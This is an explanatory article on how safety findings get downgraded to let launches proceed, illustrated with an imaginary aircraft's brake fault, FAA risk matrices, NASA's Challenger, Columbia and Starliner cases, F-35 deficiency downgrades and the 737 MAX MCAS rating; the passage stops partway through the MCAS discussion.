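# Reclassifying safety findings to allow a launch

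## What does it mean to reclassify a safety finding?

Organisations that make complicated or dangerous things usually review them before launch. Reviewers look for problems, rate how serious each one is, and hold the launch if a rating is too high. Aircraft makers, space agencies, drug companies and software firms all do some version of this, and developers of the most capable AI models have more recently begun to. Sometimes somebody lowers the rating instead of fixing the problem, so that the launch can go ahead.

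Reclassifying a safety finding means changing the rating, category or scope of a known problem, rather than changing the thing that has the problem. It is a downgrade if it makes the problem count as less serious. A downgrade may rightly correct a hasty first judgement, but it may also be the step where a safety review fails. NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 to faults that its own people had recorded and come to treat as acceptable.

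### A finding on the risk matrix

A finding is a problem, test result or concern that a reviewer has recorded. Reviewers commonly rate it by severity, which is how bad the consequences could be, and likelihood, which is how often they expect consequences that bad. A risk matrix puts severity on one axis and likelihood on the other, and gives each cell a level of risk. The matrix below follows FAA (2013), an order that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, wrote for its airports office. The office revised the order in FAA (2021).

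| Likelihood | Minimal | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Low | Medium | Medium | **High** | **High** |
| Probable | Low | Medium | Medium | **High** | **High** |
| Remote | Low | Low | Medium | **High** | **High** |
| Extremely remote | Low | Low | Low | Medium | **High** |
| Extremely improbable | Low | Low | Low | Low | Half high, half medium |

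In the matrix, high-risk cells are red, medium-risk cells are yellow and low-risk cells are green. The FAA treated high risk as unacceptable, so a proposal initially rated high-risk could not go ahead without changes. Such a rule makes the matrix a gate, a decision point that a product may not pass while findings above a set rating are open.

An imaginary company that builds a nine-seat electric aircraft adopts this matrix and rules that no paying passenger will fly while any finding is in a red cell. During 400 test landings, the brake controller twice releases the left wheel's brake for about a second, and the aircraft swerves. A test engineer writes this up. The reviewers take their severity definitions from the FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), which uses the same five category names as the matrix. They think a bad swerve could put the aircraft off the runway and seriously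 injure three or more people, so they classify the finding as Hazardous. One or two serious injuries would have made it Major.

Likelihood takes more judgement. The FAA defines it as the chance that a hazard occurs and has an effect of a given severity. The brake fails about once in 200 landings, but the reviewers need to estimate how often that ends with three people seriously hurt. The answer depends on crosswinds, wet runways and what a pilot manages to do in one second, none of which the tests covered. The reviewers settle on Remote, which combined with a severity of Hazardous falls in a red cell and stops the launch.

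The company must now choose a disposition, which means deciding whether to fix, accept, defer, waive or close the finding. If engineers rewrite the controller's software and the fault does not recur in fresh tests, the reviewers will give the remaining risk a lower rating. The FAA calls this the residual risk, and calls the risk that the reviewers first recorded the initial risk. The lower rating is not a reclassification, because the aircraft itself has changed.

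### Clearing the gate without a repair

Rewriting and retesting the software takes months, but moving the brake finding one column or one row on the matrix would put it in a yellow cell. The company also has options that do not involve moving the finding.

| Change to the record | What the reviewers do in the brake case |
|---|---|
| Lower the severity | They decide that a slide off the runway would seriously hurt one or two people, not three. Hazardous becomes Major, and the cell is yellow. |
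| Lower the assumed likelihood | They decide that dangerous crosswinds are rarer than they had thought. Remote becomes Extremely remote, and the cell is yellow. |
| Move it to a non-safety category | They refile it under maintenance, on a list that the gate does not cover. |
| Narrow the scope | They limit it to the early controllers on the test aircraft, so the production aircraft has no open finding. |
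| Reinterpret or amend the criterion | They read "open" to mean "without a planned fix", or redraw the matrix so that this cell is yellow. |
| Leave it unrated | They mark the severity as awaiting more data, and the gate counts only rated findings. |
| Close it as a duplicate or as understood | They merge it into an older yellow entry on brake wear, or close it because they have found the cause. |

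Any of these could be factually correct. The production controllers may behave better. But in every row, the brake on launch day is the same brake that failed to hold in the tests, unless something outside the record has changed.

Changing the criterion is probably the hardest kind of reclassification to spot, since the finding's own entry may stay unchanged. The wording of a scale can determine a finding's category. Under the FAA's 2023 policy, a fault that could kill one person without the loss of the aircraft is Hazardous, the second-highest category. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for US military equipment, rates any possible death as Catastrophic, the highest.

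The choice of unit can also change a finding's likelihood rating. The FAA's 2023 policy defines its likelihood rows in events per flight hour, with boundaries at powers of ten. Suppose engineers expect a certain accident once in 600,000 flights. That is about 1.7 in a million per flight, which falls in a row called Infrequent. The FAA puts the average US airline flight at two hours, so the same accident has a rate of about 0.8 in a million per flight hour, which falls one row lower, in Extremely Infrequent. The FAA asks analysts to pick the unit that fits the exposure, and gives the example of landing gear that collapses on a hard landing, where flights fit better than hours. It also lets them convert one unit into the other, so an honest analyst could put the accident in either row.

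Narrowing the scope of a finding sometimes protects passengers. If the company bars the aircraft from wet runways and operators comply, fewer passengers face the hazard, and an inspector can check compliance. But limiting the finding to the test controllers because nobody has tested the production ones does not make passengers any safer.

Some safety standards already limit this kind of reclassification. The Department of Defense lets a programme tailor the definitions or the matrix only with formal approval. It reserves the rating "Eliminated" for hazards that are no longer present, and does not accept training, warnings or protective equipment as ways to reach it. A company under that standard therefore could not give the brake that rating merely because it now understood the cause. The FAA does not let analysts use the lowest of its seven likelihood rows when their analysis rests largely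 on judgement. It also requires its offices to report and track certain hazards that they assume to be high-risk but have not finished assessing, so there is less advantage in leaving a rating blank. Refiling the brake finding under maintenance is harder to prevent, because these rules apply only to what somebody has called a hazard.

### How a waiver differs

A waiver gives permission to proceed even though the product fails a requirement, and it doesn't change the rating. In the brake case, the record would still show a red cell, along with the name of the executive who decided to fly anyway.

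NASA Ames' *Risk Management Process Requirements* (2018), which was due to expire in March 2023, set up a system of this kind for the research centre. Low risks were acceptable by default. Medium and high risks were acceptable only with a documented waiver, and high risks also needed approval from a programme management council. The project's risk executive then took ownership of the waived risk and monitored it.

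The same centre used a different process for lowering a rating. The person in charge of a risk proposed its likelihood and consequence, the risk executive checked them, and a board approved the result. That board was the severity owner, the person or body that must agree before anyone sets or changes a severity rating. The project's own manager chaired the board and appointed its members, though the centre's safety division independently reviewed the project's risk list. Under the written rules, a project had to go to the council to accept a red risk, but not if it persuaded its own board that the risk was green.

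The FAA's 2023 policy also relaxes its requirements as the assessed risk falls. Only a division's most senior managers may accept a high risk, while managers with authority over the matter may accept a medium one. Downgrading a finding from red (high) to yellow (medium) therefore removes a barrier to launch and moves the decision to more junior managers. A further downgrade to green (low) reduces the work after launch, since the FAA requires tracking and monitoring for high and medium risks but only a record of low ones.

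Waivers can also become a habit, though auditors can at least count them when they are made openly. The National Research Council, which audited NASA's safety process after the Challenger accident, found that the agency waived an average of two launch criteria per launch. It also found that the written reasons for keeping critical parts in the shuttle seemed slanted towards proving the design safe.

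The contrast matters most to people who see the finding late in the process. Under the FAA's policy, managers learn of a risk from a determination given in a briefing or a memo. The National Research Council thought it unreasonable to expect NASA's managers and boards to make their own detailed assessments of the hazards they were asked to accept. They had to rely on what the analysts sent them. If the board that clears the imaginary aircraft has forty findings to review in an afternoon, its members will read the colour given to each one, and the argument about crosswinds, with any doubts its author had, will be in an attachment.

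The same thing can happen on a larger scale in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. NASA's system safety handbook (2014) has the provider of a system write the case and the acquirer evaluate it. Suppose the aircraft company's case includes the claim that no high-risk findings are open. An airline's evaluators can confirm that claim from the company's register without learning anything about the brake.

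One remedy is to keep the old rating visible. The Department of Defense treats the first assessment of a hazard as a fixed baseline and requires a tracking system that records it alongside later assessments. Anyone who opened the brake's entry in such a system would see that its first rating was red.

### Why ratings have to move

The first rating should be open to revision, because reviewers usually make it on thin evidence. Two brake releases in 400 landings give an estimated rate of 1 in 200, but with so few events the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 1 in 1,650 to 1 in 56. That thirtyfold range is wider than a typical row of the FAA's likelihood scale, and the likelihood of an accident also depends on crosswinds, which reviewers have to guess at. The FAA prefers calculation to measurement and measurement to expert opinion, because opinion has the largest margin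 of error. The likelihood assigned to the brake accident is mostly opinion, and data from a thousand more landings could raise or lower it.

Experience after launch can also change a risk assessment. The Department of Defense expects that mishap reports and user feedback will sometimes show a known risk to be higher or lower than its analysts had recognised, and it then requires the proper authority to accept the risk again at its revised level. I suspect most engineers would agree that a standard forbidding downgrades would make reviewers slower to give high ratings.

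Rating too many things as severe can distract managers from the most serious risks. NASA's top category for shuttle parts included any part whose failure could, at worst, kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, regardless of how likely that was. The list was already long when Challenger flew, and it grew substantially after the fatal accident as NASA re-examined the whole shuttle and changed its ground rules for classification. In a post-accident audit, the National Research Council objected that treating everything on the list equally would draw senior managers away from the most likely and most threatening failures. It recommended that NASA include probability in the definitions, downgrade lower-priority items, and pass them to lower levels of management. It also called for an independent evaluation of the reasons for keeping critical parts.

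Whether a change of rating is a failure of review depends on whether it was made because of new evidence or because of the wish to launch, and on whether the reviewers would have raised the rating on evidence of the same quality. A fall in the rating does not settle much, even if it came at a convenient moment. The brake finding might go from red to yellow because the company flew another 2,000 landings in strong crosswinds and the aircraft never came near the edge of the runway. It might also go to yellow because the launch was three weeks away and somebody chose a more lenient reading of "serious injury". The colour on the register would be the same in both cases. A safe first flight would not help distinguish them, because when a hazard is remote, nearly every flight ends safely whatever the reviewers did.

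## How did NASA come to fly with faults it had rated as critical?

NASA flew the space shuttle 24 times with a booster joint that one of its engineers had wanted redesigned in 1977. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, hot gas leaked through the joint and Challenger broke up, killing all seven people aboard. Insulating foam had been coming off the shuttle's fuel tank for two decades before some of it broke open Columbia's wing in 2003, killing the crew of seven. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule lost five thrusters on its way to the International Space Station, and NASA brought its two astronauts home in a different spacecraft.

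People at NASA had recorded Starliner's thruster trouble before the flight, as they had the shuttles' faults. NASA's labels for such problems apply to different things and place different obligations on managers. The criticality definitions in the table below follow the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, and the last two rows follow NASA and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

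| Label | What it attaches to | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality 1R | Hardware with a backup, where losing both could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle | An entry on the Critical Items List, with reasons for keeping the design |
| Criticality 1 | Hardware with no backup, whose failure could do the same | The same, plus a waiver of the rule that requires a backup |
| In-flight anomaly | A problem that showed up on a flight | Managers must resolve it, or justify flying with it, before the next launch |
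| High-visibility close call | An event that hurt nobody but could have become a significant mishap | An investigation of the causes |
| Type A mishap | An event that costs $2 million or more, destroys a crewed craft, or involves an unexpected departure from controlled flight | An independent investigation |

### Challenger: a stricter rating, then a waiver

Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments. The joints that crews assembled at the launch site were called field joints, and each had two rubber O-rings to keep the burning gas in. The secondary ring was a backup in case the primary ring failed. In 1977 the contractor, Morton Thiokol, filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The pressure bent the joint's metal faces apart by as much as 0.052 inches, though Thiokol's designers had expected it to squeeze the joint shut. Later tests showed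 that the secondary ring could lose contact altogether.

Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos, which the chief of Marshall's solid rocket motor branch signed and sent to his superiors in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to either.

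In November 1980 NASA put the joint on its Critical Items List as Criticality 1R, but the text of the entry did not support that rating. According to the entry, nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum, and nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed after that. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme when Challenger was lost, later told the commission that he would have rated the joint Criticality 1 based on that wording.

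The first damage in flight came a year later, on the second shuttle mission, when hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion ever found on the primary ring of a recovered field joint. Nobody reported it at the top-level readiness review before the third mission. Marshall also failed to give it a number in the system that tracked flight problems, so there was no open finding to hold up a launch.

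On 17 December 1982 Marshall changed the joint's rating from 1R to the more serious 1. Tests that May had persuaded its managers that Ray was right and the secondary ring was not a reliable backup. The revised entry listed the effect of a leak as the loss of mission, vehicle and crew. NASA required almost every shuttle system to survive one failure and still end the mission safely. Without a reliable backup, the joint did not comply, so the agency waived the requirement for it.

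On 1 December, before the rating had changed, Howard McIntosh of Thiokol wrote the engineering case for flying. He cited the Titan rocket, which had flown successfully with a single ring in each joint, as well as leak tests, pressure tests and ground firings. He also cited a test in which the joint had moved only 0.030 inches, and concluded that the secondary ring would stay in place. Part of his case for flying without a backup was therefore that the backup worked. He told the commission that he had hoped the joint-movement test would restore the 1R rating.

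L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle mission lifted off. The waiver bypassed the formal requirements board, although the board's representatives signed it. Aldrich and Richard Kohrs, who helped review the waiver, told interviewers that NASA approved it so that the mission could fly. Weeks denied any connection between the waiver and the launch, saying that he had relied on the joint's 1980 certification review and that people in the programme thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had". The commission reported both accounts, and the dates make the first more plausible but don't prove it.

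The new rating did not change what managers believed. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle programme in Houston in 1983, testified that he had expected two working seals in most cases and had removed the R because a few extreme combinations of dimensions would leave only one. Managers at Marshall held the same view, though Ray and some of his colleagues disagreed. Nobody wrote this view into the Critical Items List or the waiver. Several Thiokol and Marshall documents tracking the erosion still listed the joint as 1R long after the change.

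In February 1984 the tenth mission came back with erosion in two joints, and this time Marshall opened a problem record. An entry of 8 March said the problem was "not a constraint to future launches", because Thiokol had calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had held pressure in the laboratory. That left a margin of 0.005 inches, if the calculation was right. A week before that entry, Keith Coates at Marshall had complained that Thiokol had not shown how well an eroded ring would seal, and that Ray disputed its figures for the movement of the joint.

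On 30 March 1984, the top-level review accepted the possibility of some erosion. Headquarters then asked for a formal review of the seals and received the final answer sixteen months later, in August 1985. Meanwhile, erosion was becoming more common. Before 1984, NASA had found one field-joint problem in nine flights. It then raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks. Some engineers suspected that the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. After the change, more than half of the missions had a field joint with erosion or escaping gas.

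By July 1985 Marshall had found a nozzle joint with an eroded secondary ring, which meant that the primary had failed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, a hold that somebody must lift before a flight can go. He waived it for six flights in a row. The senior managers who cleared Challenger's last flight did not know about the constraint. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem, and on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, staff marked it closed, although nobody had redesigned the joint. Mulloy testified that the people who ran the tracking system had closed the entry by mistake, and that it therefore did not come up as an open constraint at the final readiness review.

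*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, reports the commission's verdict that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior shuttle officials. The memos and the problem record support that verdict well, but they are weaker evidence of motive. Lunney and Mulloy may have sincerely believed that the secondary ring would work. That belief was also convenient, and nobody required them to test it before the next flight.

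### Columbia: foam becomes a repair job

Foam on the shuttle's external tank kept the supercold fuel from boiling away and ice from forming on the outside. NASA's design requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit the orbiter, but debris hit it from the first flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how managers came to treat foam loss as an acceptable part of flying and a "turnaround" problem, to be handled by the crews who repaired the orbiter between missions.

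The worst pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand near the struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that this ramp lost foam on 10 per cent of the flights for which there is visible evidence. In October 2002, on mission STS-112, a piece of the ramp struck one of the boosters and dented a metal ring.

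NASA had logged earlier known losses of foam from the ramp as in-flight anomalies. This time, shuttle managers gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy. Unlike an in-flight anomaly, an action did not have to be resolved before the next flight. Managers set the due date for 5 December, although the next mission, STS-113, was to launch in November. They later moved the date to after Columbia's mission, which followed STS-113.

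The tank project still had to explain at the STS-113 readiness review why the shuttle was safe to fly. It mostly argued that nothing had changed. It said that the ramp's design and the way workers applied the foam were the same as before, that no earlier foam loss had endangered an orbiter, and that another loss was no more or less likely than on previous flights. It concluded that the tank was safe to fly with no added risk.

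This could show at most that the next flight was as safe as the last one, and nobody had established how safe that was. Two of the board's findings, collected in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, weaken the argument further. NASA did not fully understand why the foam came off, and it had no qualified way to examine the foam on a finished tank without damaging it. The flight history was also weaker evidence than it seemed. By the later count, the ramp had shed foam on six known flights up to and including STS-112, all of which landed safely. If each loss carried the same independent chance of disaster, six safe landings could not rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a chance as high as 39 per cent per loss.

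Columbia launched on STS-107 on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later foam from the same ramp hit its left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the wing from military cameras, but managers called off the effort to get them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, wrote in an email during the flight that the STS-113 rationale had been "lousy" and still was. Yet her team still treated foam strikes as something orbiters had survived before. On 24 January it concluded that the strike did not threaten the flight but might mean repairs afterwards. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February.

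By then, managers could cite several years of lenient entries as evidence, since the foam strikes on record had led only to repairs. Each new strike they filed the same way added to that record. *History As Cause* compares this with the handling of the O-rings and treats both as examples of normalisation of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard.

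NASA's leaders had also committed to launching Node 2, a connecting module for the space station, in February 2004, and the shuttle had to fly several missions first. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the date an artificial requirement and described the resulting schedule pressure as intense. It concluded that the goal encouraged managers to keep flying after STS-112. An unexplained in-flight anomaly might have delayed STS-113 and the flights after it. The records establish the missing anomaly label, the slipping due date and the deadline, but they don't establish that the deadline was the reason for the missing label. That is a reasonable inference from the timing and from what managers were working towards, although twenty years of safe landings would also have made them less worried about foam.

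### Starliner: no label for 21 months

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA paid Boeing and SpaceX to develop separate capsules, so that one could still carry crews if the other was grounded. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, made its first test flight in December 2019 with nobody on board. Its clock was wrong, and the capsule fired its thrusters too much and missed its planned orbit. Ten thrusters failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

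Within three months, NASA declared that flight a high-visibility close call, a label it had used about 24 times since 2004, including for a spacesuit leak in 2013 that could have asphyxiated the astronaut Luca Parmitano. But the review team that NASA and Boeing had already formed had three main problems to investigate, two software errors and a communications fault. The thruster failures were not among them, perhaps because reviewers saw those failures as a result of the bad clock, and the thrusters were not fixed despite the serious label on the flight. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, has said that the investigations of this flight and of a second uncrewed one in 2022 often stopped before they reached the cause.

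NASA then accepted the risk of thruster trouble on Starliner's first flight with a crew. According to the independent investigation team, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), NASA did so without settling whether the thrusters could withstand the heat, "effectively mischaracterizing the severity" of the problem. Testing had pointed to that risk before the 2019 flight. The programme spent 41 months of the five years before launch within six months of a scheduled launch date. Michigan Public's *NASA chief blasts Boeing, space agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) reports Isaacman's view that more than 30 launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

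Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched aboard Starliner on 5 June 2024. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed, and the spacecraft could no longer move forward or fully control its direction. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA did not declare a mishap or even a close call.

NASA would not have needed a long inquiry to declare a Type A mishap. An unexpected departure from controlled flight can qualify, though the rule has exceptions, and everyone involved knew about the loss of control on the day. The cost criterion took longer to meet, but Isaacman said the cost was 100 times the $2 million threshold, which makes it about $200 million. When NASA finally declared the mishap on 19 February 2026, it cited the loss of manoeuvrability and the cost.

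The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, found that the lack of a declaration caused confusion at NASA and Boeing about who could make decisions, what the priorities were and who was responsible for the risks, SpaceQ reported. A declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said many in the workforce believed the only aim was to find a way to bring the crew back on Starliner.

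Investigators heard similar accounts in 66 interviews. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Others described yelling in meetings and managers who seemed to be lobbying for Starliner.

After the launch, the pressure to meet a launch date gave way to pressure from having to decide how to return the crew and from NASA's wish to keep two companies able to fly astronauts. In a February 2026 statement, NASA acknowledged that this wish influenced engineering and operational decisions, "especially during and immediately after the mission".

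NASA eventually made the cautious choice, landing Starliner empty in September 2024 and bringing the astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. During the empty flight, a thruster in the crew module failed, leaving only one that could control that axis. The investigators wrote that losing it as well would have meant the loss of a crew. NASA made the cautious choice despite the missing label, though Precourt thought that a prompt declaration would have "dramatically improved" the way NASA reached it.

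Accounts differ on why nobody made the declaration. Isaacman attributed it to concern for the programme's reputation, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). He was not at NASA in 2024, so this is his reading of the investigation. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, by NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), attributes it to ambiguities in the rules for reporting mishaps and notes that the flight was not classified until 21 months later.

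Both explanations could be true, because a vague rule makes it easier to put off an unwelcome decision. NASA had labelled the 2019 flight far more quickly, which is some evidence that ambiguity was not the whole explanation, but that flight involved no crew in orbit and no dispute over how to get one home. There is strong evidence that managers wanted Starliner to succeed, but the claim that they withheld the label for that reason rests mostly on Isaacman's word.

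Isaacman took care not to compare Starliner with the shuttle disasters. He noted that a NASA aircraft's recent wheels-up landing, which hurt nobody, was also a Type A mishap. The investigators wanted the label partly to get the flight into the agency's mishap database, where other programmes could learn from it. The safety panel asked NASA to require a timely declaration whenever an anomaly affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft. Howell's *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026) reports that the auditors asked for clearer classification rules and that NASA agreed.

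NASA plans to fly Boeing's capsule again, but no astronauts will board before 2028 because further safety redesigns will take months, if not years, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

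## What happens when those building an aircraft rate its faults?

NASA bought Starliner from Boeing, and NASA's managers decided how to classify the capsule's faults. In aircraft programmes, the people who have to deliver the aircraft often make that decision. The US office responsible for finishing the F-35 fighter removed 19 faults from the most serious category at one meeting in 2018. Boeing's engineers rated the danger of a new flight-control function on the 737 MAX airliner, and two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. BAE Systems, a British defence company, handed over a safety case for the Nimrod patrol aircraft without classifying a fire hazard in the hot-air pipes. Two years later, fuel caught fire on one of those pipes and destroyed a Nimrod over Afghanistan.

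### The F-35: 19 faults in one meeting

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 in three versions for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, and for allied countries. When test engineers find a design flaw, they recommend a category for it. The testing agencies, the armed services and the programme office then agree on a category and enter it in a deficiency report.

A Category I deficiency may cause death or severe injury, may cause the loss of an aircraft or major damage to it, critically restricts combat readiness, or stops the production line. A Category II deficiency could impede or constrain a mission. Each category has its own priority levels, such as High and Medium, so a high-priority Category II deficiency can still be serious.

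Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a programme must resolve its critical deficiencies before it moves beyond low-rate production, the early stage in which a manufacturer builds limited numbers while testing continues. The official who decides on that move can approve a deviation, which works like a waiver. In 2018 that official was Ellen Lord, an undersecretary of defense. Moving a fault to Category II made it less likely that the programme would need a deviation from her.

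*F-35 Program Cutting Corners to “Complete” Development* reports that on 4 June 2018 the F-35 programme's Deficiency Review Board moved 19 deficiencies from Category I to Category II, including ten that had no plan for correction. Its publisher, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), is an advocacy group that has criticised the F-35's cost and delays. POGO obtained the minutes of the meeting, but the Department of Defense and Lockheed Martin did not respond to its requests for comment, so its account lacks their explanation.

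In a few cases the board followed the test engineers' advice. POGO found no apparent justification in the minutes for the other changes. For three of the 19, the recorded reason was direction from the programme's director of engineering, Jay Fiebig. He was not at the meeting, and his deputy, Joe Krumenacker, chaired it.

| Group | People at the meeting |
|---|---|
| F-35 programme board | 11 |
| Development test teams at two bases | 11 |
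| Joint operational test team | 3 |
| Air Force combat units | 1 |
| Navy and Marine Corps combat units | 0 |

People close to the process told POGO that the 11 development testers effectively worked for the programme office. If so, 22 of the 26 people in the table had some reason to want development finished. The most senior operational tester in the room was a major, and a single lieutenant colonel represented the pilots who would fly the aircraft in combat.

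One of the 19 faults concerned the transponder, the radio that identifies the aircraft to controllers on the ground. It was supposed to switch to an emergency signal when the pilot ejected, but it did not. Unless the pilot had changed the setting by hand first, hours might pass before anybody knew about the crash. Testers had rated this Category I High. The board made it Category II High and recorded no plan to correct it. The Category I definition covers any deficiency that "may cause death", and this one may do so by delaying a rescue, even though it does not injure anyone directly.

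The board had a better case on the tailhook, which the Air Force's version uses to catch a cable in an emergency landing. The hook was swinging up and damaging the aircraft. Testers had rated the fault Category I Medium, but they agreed to downgrade it to Category II High. The board also asked for data on maintenance and replacement costs to help distinguish "major damage", which is one of the tests for Category I, from "non-major damage". The request was reasonable, but the board made it after lowering the category.

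Pilots could also see only the target coordinates they had sent to a guided bomb, not the ones it had stored. When ground troops call for an air strike near their own position, the rules of engagement require the pilot to read the coordinates back, to avoid hitting friendly troops or civilians. The Pentagon's operational testing director had called this fault a serious concern. The board also moved it from Category I to Category II, with no indication of a plan to correct it.

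The armed services' leaders wanted to begin the final round of operational tests by 15 September 2018, and programme officials had been saying for months that development would end that year. POGO argues that the downgrades let the office declare development complete without admitting to another overrun, and pushed the repairs into a later modernisation programme. The timing and the list of attendees fit that explanation, but minutes often omit the reasons for decisions, and some of the 19 faults may have deserved their new category. The three changes made at Fiebig's direction are harder to defend because the people at the meeting did not decide them, though he may have studied the faults beforehand.

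The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 111 open Category I deficiencies and 855 in Category II in January 2018. According to POGO, 90 were left in Category I after the June meeting. A shorter list is weak evidence that an aircraft is safer unless the reader knows how each fault came off the list.

GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021) reports that the programme finished developing the aircraft's original capabilities in 2018. In August 2020 the programme office determined that a simulator it needed for the remaining tests did not fully represent the aircraft. The decision on full-rate production, which officials had expected in March 2021, then had no date. The downgrades may have helped the office finish development on time, but they did not get full-rate production approved.

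That gate held back little production. Lockheed Martin had funding to deliver 90 aircraft in 2018, more than half the yearly number planned for full production, and by March 2021 the programme had delivered over 600. As POGO reported, GAO estimated in 2018 that correcting the design of aircraft bought early would cost at least another $1.4 billion.

### The 737 MAX: the function grew and the rating stayed

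In 2011, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The engines sat further forward and higher than before, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

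MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a false high reading from a sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed.

Two investigations examined how Boeing had rated this danger. Democratic staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after receiving an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. A team from several aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

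Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might switch on when it shouldn't. The danger depended on how quickly a pilot stopped it. The FAA advised test pilots to allow one second to recognise a fault and three more before reacting, and manufacturers had come to assume the same four seconds in their designs. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. Boeing assumed that a pilot could overcome that.

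In November 2012 a Boeing engineer wrote to two of the company's test pilots about simulator trials. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, had dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another had taken more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether they should rate the failure Hazardous, assuming trained pilots would respond quickly enough, or "step up to catastrophic" because some would not.

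Boeing kept the rating at Hazardous. Between 2015 and 2018 it issued six versions of an internal document that recorded both the rating and the ten-second result. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure said it found no sign that anyone had given the ten-second result to the FAA, airlines or pilots.

In Boeing's functional hazard assessment, engineers rated the effect of each failure. They did not rate unwanted MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor on the 737 MAX. A Catastrophic rating would have called the single-sensor design into question, because FAA guidance holds that no single failure should lead to a catastrophe. MCAS used at least two sensors on the Air Force tanker for which Boeing first developed it.

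The regulator backed the four-second assumption, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it. The three-second part dated back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and how to respond, unlike an airline crew on an ordinary flight. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer to react, even to events they expected. Yet the FAA asked manufacturers to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

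Boeing also had to show that a Hazardous failure was rare enough, with a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. Its safety assessment multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly. With that credit, a system that failed 1 time in 10,000 could meet the target:

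1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider this a standard approach. In its view, the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run. The credit looks harder to justify after the accidents, since both happened on ordinary passenger flights minutes after takeoff.

Test pilots had found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser much further. The redesign's effect on a single unwanted activation can be calculated from the limits on that movement and its rate of 0.27 degrees per second.

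| Design | Limit of movement | Time to reach the limit | Movement after 4 seconds | Movement after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2016 | 0.6 degrees | 2.2 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 0.6 degrees |
| After March 2016 | 2.5 degrees | 9.3 seconds | 1.1 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Under the old limit, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser 0.6 degrees and stopped before the pilot reacted, whether the pilot took four seconds or ten. Under the new limit, a pilot who took ten seconds faced more than twice as much movement as one who took four. The table shows that the pilot's reaction time had become much more important, though it does not measure the danger directly, because a given movement has less effect at low speed.

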